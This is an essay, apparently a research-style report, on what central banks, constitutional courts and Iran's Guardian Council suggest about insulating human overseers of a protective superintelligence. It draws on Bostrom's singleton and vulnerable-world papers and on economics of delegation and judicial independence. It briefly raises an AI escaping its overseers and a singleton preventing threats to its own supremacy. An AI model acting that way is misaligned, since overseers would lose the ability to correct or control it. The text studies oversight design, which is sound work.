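# Insulated custodial bodies: what central banks, constitutional courts and Iran's Guardian Council suggest for overseeing a protective superintelligence

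## What an insulated custodial body is

A custodial body is an institution that holds power in order to guard a fixed purpose, called its mandate, and that the law partly shields from current politicians. Examples include a central bank that guards the value of a currency and a constitutional court. The people who sit on the body (governors, judges and, in Iran, also clerical jurists) are its custodians, and the rules that shield it from politicians are its insulation.

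Such bodies are relevant to the oversight of advanced AI. Suppose someone builds a protective superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people whose task is to prevent catastrophes such as engineered plagues, nuclear wars or other dangerous AIs. If it worked, whoever could instruct it would hold the most valuable office in history, and every government and faction would have a reason to want that office or to want its holders removed. The obvious response is to put the office out of politicians' reach. States have tried this with lesser offices for generations, so we can study the results.

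### The five devices of insulation

Lawmakers who want to shield a body have roughly five things to work with.

- Appointment, meaning who picks the custodians. In Germany the two chambers of the legislature each elect half the judges of the Federal Constitutional Court, by two-thirds majorities, so a government with a bare majority cannot fill the bench alone.
- Term, meaning how long custodians stay and when their seats fall vacant. Members of Iran's Guardian Council serve six years, but under Article 92, in the English translation published as *Iran > Constitution*, half of the first members had to leave by lot after three. The lottery created staggered terms: seats fall vacant at different times, which makes it harder for one government to fill them all at once.
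- Removal. By statute, a US president may remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, only "for cause". This is for-cause protection, and it means that a governor can lose the job for misconduct or incapacity but not for a view on interest rates.
- Money. The Federal Reserve covers its costs from its own operations, so Congress cannot starve it by voting it a smaller budget.
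- Finality of decisions. The Guardian Council's interpretation of Iran's constitution is authoritative once three-quarters of its members consent, and Article 98 provides for no appeal.

The devices depend on one another. A long term does little to protect a custodian who can be dismissed at will, and the Guardian Council's clerics are roughly in that position. The Office of the Supreme Leader's *Leadership in the Constitution of the Islamic Republic of Iran* lists dismissing them among the Leader's powers and specifies no grounds. All five devices are legal rules, and together they make up a body's legal independence. Its actual independence is how freely it acts in practice, which can be much less, since a governor with strong statutory protection can still check with the president's office before every decision.

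### Three families

Central banks issue money, set short-term interest rates and often hold a country's foreign reserves. Their usual mandate is to keep prices stable, and sometimes also to keep employment high. The usual reason for insulating them is that politicians like cheap credit near an election. A central bank carries out most of its own decisions. For example, it can change the rate it pays commercial banks on their deposits without any action by a minister.

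Constitutional courts decide whether laws agree with the constitution and can strike down the ones that don't. Germany, Hungary and Poland each have a separate court for this, while in the United States the Supreme Court does the same work alongside ordinary appeals. These courts have no police and no treasury, so a ruling against a government takes effect only if officials comply. A hostile government can therefore leave the judges in their seats and ignore them, an option it lacks against a central bank.

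Iran's clerical bodies are the least familiar group. The Supreme Leader, a senior cleric, commands the armed forces and sets the state's general policies. The office is openly that of a caretaker. Twelver Shia Muslims believe that their twelfth imam has been hidden since the ninth century and will return, and under Article 5 of the constitution a just and pious jurist leads the community until then. The Guardian Council, half clerics and half lawyers, checks legislation against Islam and the constitution and supervises national elections. The Assembly of Experts, made up of elected clerics, chooses the Leader and may dismiss him. It last chose a Leader in March 2026, after an American and Israeli attack killed Ali Khamenei. His son Mojtaba became the third Leader. This was the first hereditary succession since the 1979 revolution overthrew the monarchy (Sykes, 2026, *Iran picks Khamenei's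 son as next supreme leader, Fars says*).

The drafters of the Iranian bodies used the same devices (fixed terms, split appointment and final interpretation) for a larger job than keeping prices stable. The bodies may seem out of place beside the Bundesbank, because their mandate is religious and the men who hold it rule the country outright. The comparison is uncomfortable, but because of that larger job, Iran is a closer comparison than most central banks for an office with power over everything else.

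### Where the idea of a guardian machine comes from

Much of the case for such a guardian comes from two papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, though neither proposes one outright.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify, as would a friendly superintelligent machine if nothing else were strong enough to thwart its plans. Bostrom imagined that such a machine might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as security and otherwise leaving people alone. A protective superintelligence is roughly this kind of singleton.

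A singleton is attractive because it can solve coordination problems. For example, it can end an arms race that independent states are stuck in because none dares to leave, even though all would prefer it to end.

The case for needing something this drastic came later, when Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization first leaves its present state, which Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from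 doing things that nearly everyone abhors, no mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states, and human motives vary so much that a few people would wreck civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

The best-known illustration is "easy nukes". Making an atomic bomb takes kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to get. If physics had instead allowed people to make one from a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery, secrecy would fail because other physicists would rediscover the method, and confiscation would fail because glass and metal are everywhere. Deterrence would work on most people, but Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could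 not be deterred. In a world of eight billion, that would be over 8,000 people, each able to destroy a city.

After ruling out the partial remedies, Bostrom is left with two general ones. The first is preventive policing good enough to catch practically everyone who starts preparing such an act. In his sketch, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI sorts the footage, and human officers review whatever looks suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. The second is global governance strong enough to bind states. Policing citizens would not keep states from using a weapon that favors whichever strikes first, and Bostrom suspects that better domestic control could even make wars between states worse. Some black balls would require both remedies, which a protective superintelligence is, in effect, meant to provide in one machine.

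Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also declined to judge whether the remedies would be worth their dangers. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warned against relying too heavily on governance. The question of overseers arises even if the hypothesis is false, as long as people with the means to build a guardian come to believe it, perhaps after one bad scare.

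Bostrom argues that a vulnerability might give only hours or days of warning, so the means of stopping it would already have to be on standby. He acknowledges that a surveillance system on standby is "turnkey totalitarianism" and carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it. If he is right about the timing, the guardian is a standing office that somebody has to hold through long stretches when nothing is happening, rather than an emergency committee that dissolves after a month.

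### Why people would sit above the machine

Discussions of a guardian AI usually assume human overseers. Bostrom's two papers support this assumption only loosely, since neither describes a board that instructs a superintelligence. The 2005 paper says that a singleton's inhabitants, or their elected representatives, could decide its goals. The later paper suggests building a surveillance system that can operate only with permission from several independent parties.

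There are still ordinary reasons for the assumption. Designers might give the machine a slightly wrong goal, and then someone has to be able to correct it. The mandate also needs interpreting, and most people would want humans to do that. Even a numerical threshold like the 15 percent above leaves open how probable a disaster must be before the machine may act, and what it may do to the people causing it.

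There is a snag, and it follows from Bostrom's own definition. A friendly machine counts as a singleton only if nothing can thwart its plans. If a group of overseers can countermand it, the machine is not the highest decision-making agency; they are. If they can't, they are an audience. So any arrangement in which human oversight works puts the powers in that definition into the hands of a few people, including the power to prevent threats to their own supremacy. The custodial body to worry about is therefore the overseers, with the machine as their instrument. (A machine that escaped its overseers would be a different and possibly worse problem, but not one that central banks have anything to teach about.)

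### Three ways to fail

The most familiar failure is capture, in which a body comes to serve a ruler, a party or a faction instead of its mandate. A common method is packing, which means gaining control by adding seats, emptying them or filling them out of turn. Capture can also happen without a change in membership, if the custodians are frightened or ambitious enough.

The harm from capture depends on what exists outside the captured body. Bostrom pointed out that if one state goes wrong, its competitors may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and its reformers can point to better-run neighbors. Savers under a captured central bank can often buy a foreign currency. A bad singleton would face none of these corrections. According to the 2019 paper, a captured world government might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way to live.

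Paralysis is the failure in which a body cannot act even though nobody has captured it. Under Article 93 of Iran's constitution, parliament has no legal status unless a Guardian Council exists, except to approve its own members' credentials and to elect the Council's six lawyers. Anyone who could keep the Council from forming could therefore disable parliament too. The constitution does provide for some other deadlocks. When parliament and the Guardian Council cannot agree on a bill, a further council, whose members the Leader appoints, takes up the dispute. If the Leader dies or falls ill, a council of three takes over his duties.

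Those provisions cover a Leader who is known to be dead or incapable, but they are less help with one whom nobody can see. Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, reported in July that Mojtaba Khamenei's whereabouts had been a mystery since his appointment, and that he had not sent even a written message to his father's main funeral ceremonies. His predecessor died in an airstrike, so he has good reason to stay hidden, and his absence doesn't show that the office had stopped working. But only the Assembly of Experts can determine that a Leader has become incapable, and the public cannot check that judgment if it never sees him.

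Protection against capture tends to make paralysis more likely. If nine of twelve members must agree on an interpretation, an outsider has to win over nine people to control the outcome, but any four can block it. Bostrom's safeguard of several independent permissions has the same effect, since any party whose consent the system needs can stop it. A guardian with a few hours' warning of a plague can't take a year to decide, as a constitutional court can with a hard case.

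The last failure is entrenchment, in which a body keeps the people in power where they are by doing what its designers wanted. This is harder to see because the body is working as intended. In Iran the Leader selects the Guardian Council's clerics, the Council supervises elections to the Assembly of Experts, and the Assembly is the only body that can dismiss the Leader. This arrangement can protect the Leader without anyone bribing a judge or adding a seat. The Assembly's choice of the late Leader's son to succeed him fits the pattern, although one succession during a war is weak evidence of how the system works in calmer times.

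Defenders of the arrangement make a serious argument that keeping certain people out of power is the Council's mandate. The constitution establishes the Council to safeguard Islamic ordinances and the constitution itself, and it would fail at that job if it let declared enemies of both take over the state. But a power to exclude enemies of the system will also work against critics of its present leaders, and the officials who hold that power owe their seats, directly or indirectly, to the Leader. Restoring the original rules is the natural remedy for a captured court, but it would change nothing here because the Council already operates under its original rules.

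Overseers of a protective superintelligence could reach the same position in good faith. A reckless successor gaining control of the machine would be a catastrophe, so overseers with a mandate to prevent catastrophes would have good reason to start vetting successors.

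## Why governments give power away

A government that insulates its central bank can no longer cut interest rates before an election, and one that sets up a strong court may see its own laws struck down. Economists have the most exact account of why a government would accept this loss of power. In their account, even a government that means well and understands the economy can do better by limiting its own choices.

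### Promises that nobody believes

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott illustrated the problem with a flood plain. Ideally nobody would build houses there, but once houses are standing, the government's best option is to pay for dams and levees. Even if it announces in advance that it won't, people will build because they know it will, and the government will then protect their houses. Patents raise the same problem. The promise of a monopoly encourages invention, but once an invention exists, the public would gain from free copying.

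Plans like these are time-inconsistent. They are best when the government makes them, but when it has to carry them out, it has a reason to do something else, because people have already acted on their expectations and the government takes those actions as given. Kydland and Prescott were clear that this can happen even when the government weighs the whole future correctly.

Inflation made the argument famous. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) treats inflation as a game between a policymaker and the public. Workers and firms first agree on wages based on the inflation they expect, and the policymaker then chooses actual inflation. If it is higher than expected, labor costs firms less in real terms, so they hire more and output rises for a while. The policymaker has good reason to want the extra output, because taxes and unemployment benefits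 keep employment below its efficient level.

A simplified version of the game needs only one formula. The government tries to make this loss as small as possible:

π² + λ(π − πᵉ − k)²

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, k is the extra output the government wants, and λ is how much it cares about output compared with inflation. All rates are in percent, and each point of surprise inflation adds one percent to output.

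Let λ = 0.5 and k = 4, and suppose the government promises zero inflation and everyone believes it. Keeping the promise gives a loss of 8, while inflation of 1.33 gives a loss of only 5.33, so the government breaks its promise. But the public can work this out too, and will stop expecting zero inflation. If people expect 1.33, the government's best choice is 1.78, and if they expect 1.78, it is 1.93. Expectations settle at 2, where the government's best choice is the inflation people expect.

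For any given expectation πᵉ, the loss is smallest at π = λ(πᵉ + k)/(1 + λ). If people expect correctly, πᵉ equals π, and the equation reduces to π = λk. Surprise inflation is then zero, so output does not rise. Everyone is worse off, because the loss is 12, compared with 8 under a promise that the government could have kept.

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a "conservative" central banker, who puts less weight on output than society does. A banker with λ = 0.1 produces inflation of 0.4. The loss, measured with society's λ of 0.5, is 8.16, almost as low as when the promise is kept.

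A strict central banker does less to protect output when a shock hits. Suppose an oil shortage cuts output by 3 percent after workers have signed their contracts. A policymaker with λ = 0.5 would let inflation rise by one point to cushion the blow, and output would fall by 2 percent. The strict banker would allow only about 0.3 points, and output would fall by 2.7 percent. With these numbers, the strict banker is still the better choice unless shocks are very large, with a standard deviation above 6.6 percent of output. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. Custodians chosen for their zeal about one goal, in central banks and elsewhere, will tend to neglect other harms.

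In theory, a different mandate can avoid this drawback. Lars Svensson, in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, showed that the government can appoint a banker with ordinary preferences and set the inflation target below the rate it wants by the amount of the expected bias. If that bias is two percentage points, a government that wants zero inflation would tell its bank to aim for −2 percent. The method is more complicated if output recovers slowly from shocks.

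### Whoever can appoint can take back

All of this assumes that the government leaves the banker alone. Bennett McCallum argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that contracts between governments and central banks don't remove the inconsistency but "merely relocate it". A government tempted to break a promise about inflation is just as tempted to break one about the central bank, by dismissing the governor or rewriting the terms of the job. McCallum also doubted that a central bank needs an outside commitment at all, since it can foresee the result of trying to boost the economy with surprise inflation and choose not to try.

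Defenders of delegation replied that taking power back is harder than breaking a promise. *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (Rotondi, 2000) reviewed this debate, in which the arguments rely mostly on three features of delegation.

- Delay. Surprise inflation helps only while existing wage contracts last. If replacing the governor takes longer than that, workers will have adjusted before the new governor can surprise them.
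- Visibility. The public can't easily tell whether a small rise in inflation was deliberate, but it can see a government sack a governor or amend the central bank law.
- Reputation. A government that attacks its own institution loses credibility at once. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, had already shown that reputation can partly replace formal rules, though less well when the policymaker cares little about the future.

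Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, tested the reply by adding a cost of changing the banker's terms to the model. In Rotondi's restatement, with the numbers used above, inflation falls from 2 to about 0.6 if the government gives this cost the same weight as inflation, and to 0.2 if it gives the cost four times that weight. Inflation reaches zero only if the cost is infinite. Jensen also found that when the game repeats every year, these costs can make the ideal policy less credible, because they reduce the punishment for cheating by more than they reduce the gain. Rotondi answered that this leaves out the banker, who has his own reputation to protect. With such a banker, high but finite costs can be enough.

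I find it hard to see how McCallum could be wrong about the logic.

Delegation can't create commitment by itself, but it can make a commitment harder to break. How much that helps depends on how tempted the government is to break it. In Jensen's model, the inflation that remains grows in proportion to k, the gain the government seeks, so a deterrent that protects interest rates from a government seeking a little extra growth would do much less to protect an office that controlled a superintelligence.

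*Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure* (Halac and Yared, 2020) starts from the position McCallum describes, with no outside enforcer. In their model, the best arrangement is a cap on inflation, backed by the threat of a period of high inflation if the bank breaks it. If extreme political pressure is rare enough, the best arrangement lets the bank break the cap under such pressure and restores the cap after the period of high inflation. A well-designed system can therefore allow occasional failures of insulation, provided it survives them. A guardian against extinction can't count on surviving a failure the way a central bank usually can.

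McCallum (2010) gives a simple defense of central bank independence in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*. He argues that easy money raises output within two or three months but raises inflation only after a year or two. An impatient policymaker will therefore choose too much inflation, and insulation helps because it lets custodians wait.

### Insurance for the losers

Politicians may also delegate for less public-spirited reasons, such as holding a coalition together or pleasing powerful constituents. Bernhard, Broz and Clark (2002), in *The Political Economy of Monetary Institutions*, pointed out that if central bank independence simply made everyone better off, every country should have adopted it. Yet among the countries in their data that reformed their central bank laws between 1950 and 1989, thirteen increased independence and twelve reduced it.

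Governments may also give power away to cover a weakness. In the Mercatus Center interview *Paul Tucker on Central Bank Independence and Unelected Power*, Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, suggested that a left-wing government freed the Bank because the government was vulnerable on monetary policy. He thought right-wing parties had been content to keep control because they expected the left to mismanage money and lose office over it.

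The leading theory of why politicians create strong courts also centers on party competition. Ginsburg (2002) called it the insurance model in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*. The people who write a constitution don't know who will win the next election. A court that can strike down laws will constrain them if they win but protect them if they lose. They should therefore accept the court if the probability of losing, multiplied by the harm they would suffer in opposition, exceeds the harm the court would do them. A party that sees a 60 percent chance of defeat and rates the harm of being in opposition at 10 should accept a court if it rates the harm from the court at less than 6. If it sees only a 10 percent chance of defeat, it should refuse any court whose harm it rates above 1.

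In the economists' account, a government limits its own power, whereas Ginsburg's drafters want to limit someone else's. The two accounts lead to opposite predictions about dominant parties. If courts exist to make a dominant party's promises believable, a larger party should have a stronger court, because its small rivals have more to fear. If courts are insurance, a dominant party has little reason to create a strong one. Ginsburg compared eighteen countries, using data from Eastern Europe, and found more independent and powerful courts where politics was divided or deadlocked. This supports the insurance account, though the sample is small.

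A party that supports an independent court as insurance against losing an election needs a reason to keep supporting it after winning. Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, modeled the court as a way for rival parties to enforce mutual restraint. In his model, the parties keep supporting the court only if politics is competitive enough, the court's doctrine is moderate enough, and the parties both dislike risk and look ahead. A party that no longer expects to lose therefore has no reason to keep supporting the court. But according to the theory in *Judges and Politicians*, competition makes courts less independent in regimes that are neither settled democracies nor settled autocracies, because weak incumbents need obedient judges more than strong ones do.

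If the insurance theory is right, rivals have a reason to agree on independent overseers for a protective superintelligence before they know who will control it. Once one of them gains control, the winner no longer has that reason.

Ran Hirschl gives a less flattering account of the same courts. *The Political Origins of the New Constitutionalism* argues that the spread of judicial power comes from a bargain between political elites who feel threatened, influential economic interests and ambitious judges, and that commitment to democracy or universal rights does little to drive it. *The Political Origins of Judicial Empowerment through Constitutionalization* (2018) applies the argument to reforms in Canada (1982), New Zealand (1990), Israel (1992) and South Africa (1993). In his account, elites who expect to lose elections to rising groups move important decisions into courts, where their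 preferences are more likely to survive.

Ginsburg's and Hirschl's theories overlap more than they seem to. Ginsburg allowed that designers will want judicial review more if they expect the judges to be loyal to them, which is much of what Hirschl describes. The theories differ on who benefits later, though nobody can tell which one fits a court when it opens. A court that works as insurance should protect whichever side is out of power, including the founders' enemies, while a court that locks in an outgoing elite will keep siding with that elite.

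### Guardianship as a duty

None of these explanations fits Iran's Supreme Leader very well, because the doctrine behind the office doesn't treat its power as something that voters or politicians gave away.

An older Iranian arrangement did resemble a constitutional court. The constitutional supplement of 1907 provided for a committee of at least five senior clerics whose only power was to reject bills that conflicted with Islam. Parliament would still make the laws and ministers would still govern. In practice, the committee barely functioned.

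Ruhollah Khomeini, who led the 1979 revolution, wanted much more than a veto. In *Islamic Government*, a series of lectures he gave in the Iraqi city of Najaf in early 1970, he argued that religious scholars have a duty to bring about an Islamic state. He began from the premise that laws cannot put a society right by themselves but need someone to carry them out. In his view, this is why God provided a form of government along with the law, and why the Prophet ruled as well as preached.

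Kadivar, an Iranian scholar of Islamic law, summarizes the doctrine as holding that God has delegated guardianship over the people to just jurists while the twelfth imam is hidden. Under this doctrine, their authority in public affairs is as great as that of the Prophet and the imams, and government without a jurist's permission is illegitimate.

Khomeini's argument is coherent if one accepts its premises. Its first step, that a prohibition is useless if nobody can enforce it, is hard to dismiss even if one doesn't. Bostrom's case for preventive policing rests on the same claim. The problem is the source of the authority. A parliament that creates a central bank can change its mandate, which McCallum saw as the weak point of delegation. Khomeini's doctrine removes this weakness by denying that parliament granted the power. It also removes the usual remedy for a bad guardian, because the people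 cannot withdraw a mandate they never gave. Overseers who believed their authority came from the need to protect humanity's survival would be in a similar position.

### Which mandates may be delegated

Tucker's book *Unelected Power* (2018) sets out when a democracy may insulate a body from elected politicians. Tucker argued in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that expertise is not a good enough reason, because experts can advise politicians, who then decide. The better reason is Kydland and Prescott's, that insulated officials can keep a promise that politicians would break. But commitment problems occur throughout government, so Tucker added further conditions. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints all seven. Tucker wrote them for agencies working under an elected legislature, so the last two columns below apply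 them beyond their original use.

| Tucker's test | Stable prices | A constitution | "Protect humanity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal can be specified | Yes, as a number | Partly; the text is fixed but often vague | No |
| Society's preferences are stable and concern a major social cost | Yes | Mostly | Yes on survival, no on what to give up for it |
| There is a problem of credible commitment | Yes | Yes; majorities want to bend the rules | Yes |
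| The tools should work, and outside experts can judge them | Mostly | Partly; officials must comply | Unknown |
| The body makes no big choices about distribution, values or political power | Mostly | No | No |
| The legislature can oversee the body | Yes | Only in part; the court polices the legislature | Doubtful |
| Public esteem can bind the officials to the goal | Yes | Yes | Doubtful; success is hard to see |

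Price stability meets the criteria best, though not perfectly. Money and Banking noted that the Federal Reserve has several unranked goals, and that tools such as large asset purchases may shift wealth between groups.

Constitutional courts fail Tucker's fifth test, since judges decide questions of basic values and of who holds power. The insurance theory explains why democracies keep them anyway. If the governing majority interpreted the constitution, it would be judging its own case. A body that fails Tucker's tests may therefore still be justified, but on other grounds, and the insurance theory provides those grounds only while the parties take turns in office.

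"Protect humanity" fails more of the tests, and fails them more badly. People disagree about how much privacy or national sovereignty to surrender for a small reduction in risk, even though almost everyone wants to survive, and the overseers would be making that choice for everybody. The mandate passes the commitment test but creates the same problem as the flood plain, because a laboratory that expects the guardian to contain any accident has less reason to prevent one. The guardian could threaten not to contain a careless laboratory's accident, but nobody would believe the threat if the accident could cause a pandemic.

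In *Unelected Power*, a set of slides with the same title as the book, Tucker (2023) argued that if a power cannot satisfy the principles, insulating it creates a legitimacy problem without a remedy, and keeping it under political control is sensible. That is good advice for most policies, but political control of a protective superintelligence would give whoever won the last election the means to prevent another.

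A narrower mandate would do better. Financial stability is a useful comparison because it also involves preventing rare disasters, and success is similarly hard to observe. Tucker suggested stating that goal as a limit on how often a severe crisis may be expected over a given period. A legislature could set a similar limit for engineered pandemics and name the actions the guardian may take to meet it. The overseers would still have serious choices to make, but others could check at least some of them.

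Even a narrow mandate would be hard to keep to in an emergency. Under Tucker's design rules, only the legislature, or elected ministers using powers it has given them, may extend a body's powers during a disaster. If a threat leaves only hours to respond, these politicians may have no time to decide. They would have to approve a list of extraordinary measures in advance, and the overseers would have to refuse any measure not on it, even one they believed would work.

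## How independence is measured in law and in practice

A central bank's statute defines its legal independence. Its actual independence is harder to observe, because a governor who gives in to a president rarely says so. Researchers have built some measures from legal texts and others from signs of how officials behave, and the two kinds often give different results.

### Scoring the law

In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti scored the central bank laws of up to 72 countries from the 1950s to the 1980s. They coded 16 features of each law from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent) and combined them into a weighted average.

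| Part of the law | Weight | What earns the top score |
|---|---|---|
| The governor | 0.20 | A term of more than eight years, appointment by the bank's own board, no provision for dismissal, no other government job |
| Making policy | 0.15 | The bank alone sets monetary policy, wins conflicts over its legal goals and has an active role in the government's budget |
| Objectives | 0.15 | Stable prices are the main or only goal, and the bank has the final word if other goals conflict with it |
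| Lending to the government | 0.50 | No loans to the government, or strict limits on their size, length and interest rate |

Suppose a law gives the governor a seven-year term (0.75), lets the legislature choose the governor (0.5), allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.83) and bars the governor from other government jobs (1). These scores average 0.77, which adds about 0.15 to the total, while perfect scores on lending would add 0.5.

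That weighting makes sense for studying inflation, since a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can pay its bills with new money, but it makes the index a poor guide to insulation in general. A country can score well even if ministers can dismiss the governor at will, and the index leaves out every board member except the governor. The score for objectives measures how strongly the mandate focuses on a single goal, not how free the bank is from politicians, as Cukierman and colleagues acknowledged.

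In the 1980s West Germany had the highest score, 0.69. The United States scored 0.48, Japan 0.18 and Poland 0.10. The median was almost the same for industrial countries (0.33) and developing ones (0.34), which is odd if the scores measure how central banks operate in practice.

The legal scores did not capture how Argentina's central bank worked in practice. By law its governor served four years, but by custom the governor offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed. From 1950 to 1989 the average governor lasted about a year. Cukierman and colleagues therefore also measured turnover, the number of new governors per year. They reasoned that independence probably suffers once turnover exceeds 0.2 to 0.25, meaning that governors last less than four or five years, because politicians can more easily control a governor whose time in office is shorter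 than their own.

Low turnover is harder to interpret, because an obedient governor may keep the job for decades. Iceland changed governors once in 29 years and had the highest inflation of any industrial country in the sample.

Newer datasets cover more of the world but still measure independence as written in law. Garriga's *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (2025) codes 192 countries from 1970 to 2023 and records whether each reform raised or lowered independence. Romelli's *Trends in central bank independence* documents 370 reforms in data covering 155 countries from 1923 to 2023. The long-term trend toward greater legal independence continued after the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. But Romelli (2021) found that the significant improvements came in a few areas, such as the bank's objectives and its lending to the government, so a rising score doesn't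 necessarily mean that governors have become harder to dismiss.

### Does legal independence lower inflation?

The best-known early evidence for the benefits of central bank independence came from Alesina and Summers in 1993. They compared rich countries over several decades and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, without visibly slower growth or higher unemployment. Their chart became a standard argument for reform.

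Cukierman and colleagues had already found that legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but made no detectable difference in developing countries, where more frequent turnover of governors went with much higher inflation. Suppose one developing country replaces its governor every five years and has 10 percent inflation. If an otherwise similar country replaces its governor about every 17 months, their estimate implies that its inflation would be roughly 30 percent.

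Part of that link exists because inflation causes turnover. High turnover in one decade predicted high inflation in the next, but high inflation also predicted high turnover. Governments sack governors when prices are out of control, and the new governors are then less able to resist government pressure.

Adam Posen made a more basic objection in the 1990s, arguing that banks and other financial firms that dislike inflation lobby for an independent central bank and defend it when it raises interest rates. If so, their influence produces both the statute and the low inflation, and copying the statute into a country without such a lobby would do little to reduce inflation. In 1997, Campillo and Miron compared a wider range of countries and likewise found that legal independence explained little about inflation, and that economic conditions such as openness to trade explained more. The Congressional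 Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* includes the same objection from critics, that a desire for stability may lead to independent central banks rather than the reverse.

Later work has not confirmed a simple link between central bank independence and lower inflation. VoxEU's *Central bank independence and transparency* reports a new test, using both the 1992 data and a newer index, that found a weak or nonexistent relationship between the two. Garriga (2016), in *Central Bank Independence in the World*, found that independence's links with inflation, unemployment and growth depend heavily on which countries are in the sample.

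Even in rich countries, the result came entirely from the limits on lending. When Cukierman and colleagues separated the parts of their index, rules about the governor, policymaking and objectives added nothing significant. So the law that seems to have worked best limited one kind of transaction, which outsiders can check in the bank's accounts. The cross-country evidence that statutes protect central bankers from pressure is much weaker.

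### Pressure the law doesn't record

A government can leave a central bank's statute unchanged and pressure the people who run the bank instead. *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* models this as a bargaining problem and predicts that populist politicians will often get a nominally independent bank to comply without changing its legal status.

The economist Carola Binder measured how often central banks face political pressure. She searched country analysts' regular reports on 118 central banks, quarter by quarter from 2010, for accounts of pressure or interference. She recorded whether politicians wanted easier or tighter policy and whether the bank reportedly resisted or gave in. In *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, Binder (2019) reported that 39 percent of the banks had faced pressure at least once. Just over 5 percent faced it in an average quarter, and 14 percent did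 in the first quarter of 2019, the highest share in the data. More than 90 percent of cases involved demands for easier money. The journal version (Binder 2021), which covers 2010 to 2018, reported that about 10 percent of banks faced pressure in an average year.

These figures depend on what analysts noticed. They include a minister's complaint on television but may omit a rate cut that a governor makes after a private phone call. The most obedient banks could therefore appear to face little political pressure.

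The United States offers a rare view of quiet political pressure on a central bank because archivists keep minute-by-minute diaries of presidents' days. *Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) found more than 800 contacts between presidents and Federal Reserve officials in the diaries from 1933 to 2016, 92 percent of them with the Fed's chair. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six, a difference that a legal index of independence would capture little of.

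Most contacts are innocent, since a president may just want advice in a recession. Drechsel therefore built the study around one episode in which the motive seems clear. Nixon believed tight money had helped cost him the 1960 election, and in 1971 he wanted easy money before the next one. He had appointed Arthur Burns, a friend and former adviser, to chair the Fed, and joked at the ceremony that he hoped Burns would independently conclude that Nixon's views were right. They had 17 contacts in the third quarter of 1971 and 17 more in the fourth, compared with an average of three per quarter between 1933 and 2016.

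In his diary, Burns describes the pressure vividly but never admits that he gave in. The votes of the Fed's interest-rate committee are better evidence. Before the 1972 election, 20 of 22 dissenting votes under Burns favored tighter policy than the committee adopted; afterward, 12 of 17 favored easier policy. Drechsel also mentions another reading, from the economist Robert Hetzel, who argued that Burns sincerely blamed inflation on forces such as union power, not on monetary policy.

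To estimate the effects, Drechsel used a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which each variable depends on recent values of all the others. The variables include contacts, interest rates, prices, output and government finances. Drechsel then sorted the surprises, or changes the equations fail to predict, by cause. Drechsel defined a political pressure shock as a surprise that raises contacts, lowers interest rates and raises prices at first, and required such shocks to be the main reason for the jump in contacts in late 1971.

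A shock of ten extra contacts lowers interest rates by about one percentage point and eventually raises prices by about 4 percent. Six months of pressure at half Nixon's level would be 17 contacts, or 1.7 times that shock, which gives the headline figure of a price increase of about 7 percent over the following decade. Drechsel's *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), an earlier version, put the increase above 8 percent.

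The method assumes that prices first rise slightly, so only the later size and persistence of the increase are findings. Both are uncertain, since even the 68 percent range excludes zero only at some points in the decade. Pressure on the Fed also explains only part of 1970s inflation, since US prices doubled between 1971 and 1981. Still, the results held up when Drechsel added Lyndon Johnson's pressure in the 1960s as a second episode.

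Drechsel found little sign that political pressure raised output or lowered unemployment. Prices rose without a boom, as in the inflation model described earlier. One likely reason is that the pressure was public. Newspapers discussed it, and it raised expected inflation more than an ordinary rate cut does. Posen's objection about differences between countries applies less here because the comparison follows a single country over time. This is the best evidence in this literature that political interference does harm, though it depends heavily on the case of one president.

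### Measuring courts

Constitutional courts have no equivalent of the inflation rate, which can be used to judge central banks. If a court rarely strikes down laws, it may be timid, or the government may be passing laws that are constitutional.

*A Global Measure of Judicial Independence, 1948–2012* (Linzer and Staton, 2015) combines eight existing indicators into one estimate, from 0 to 1, for 200 countries. It counts judges as independent if they decide without outside influence and can expect governments to carry out their decisions, so a court that officials ignore would score low even if it resisted outside influence.

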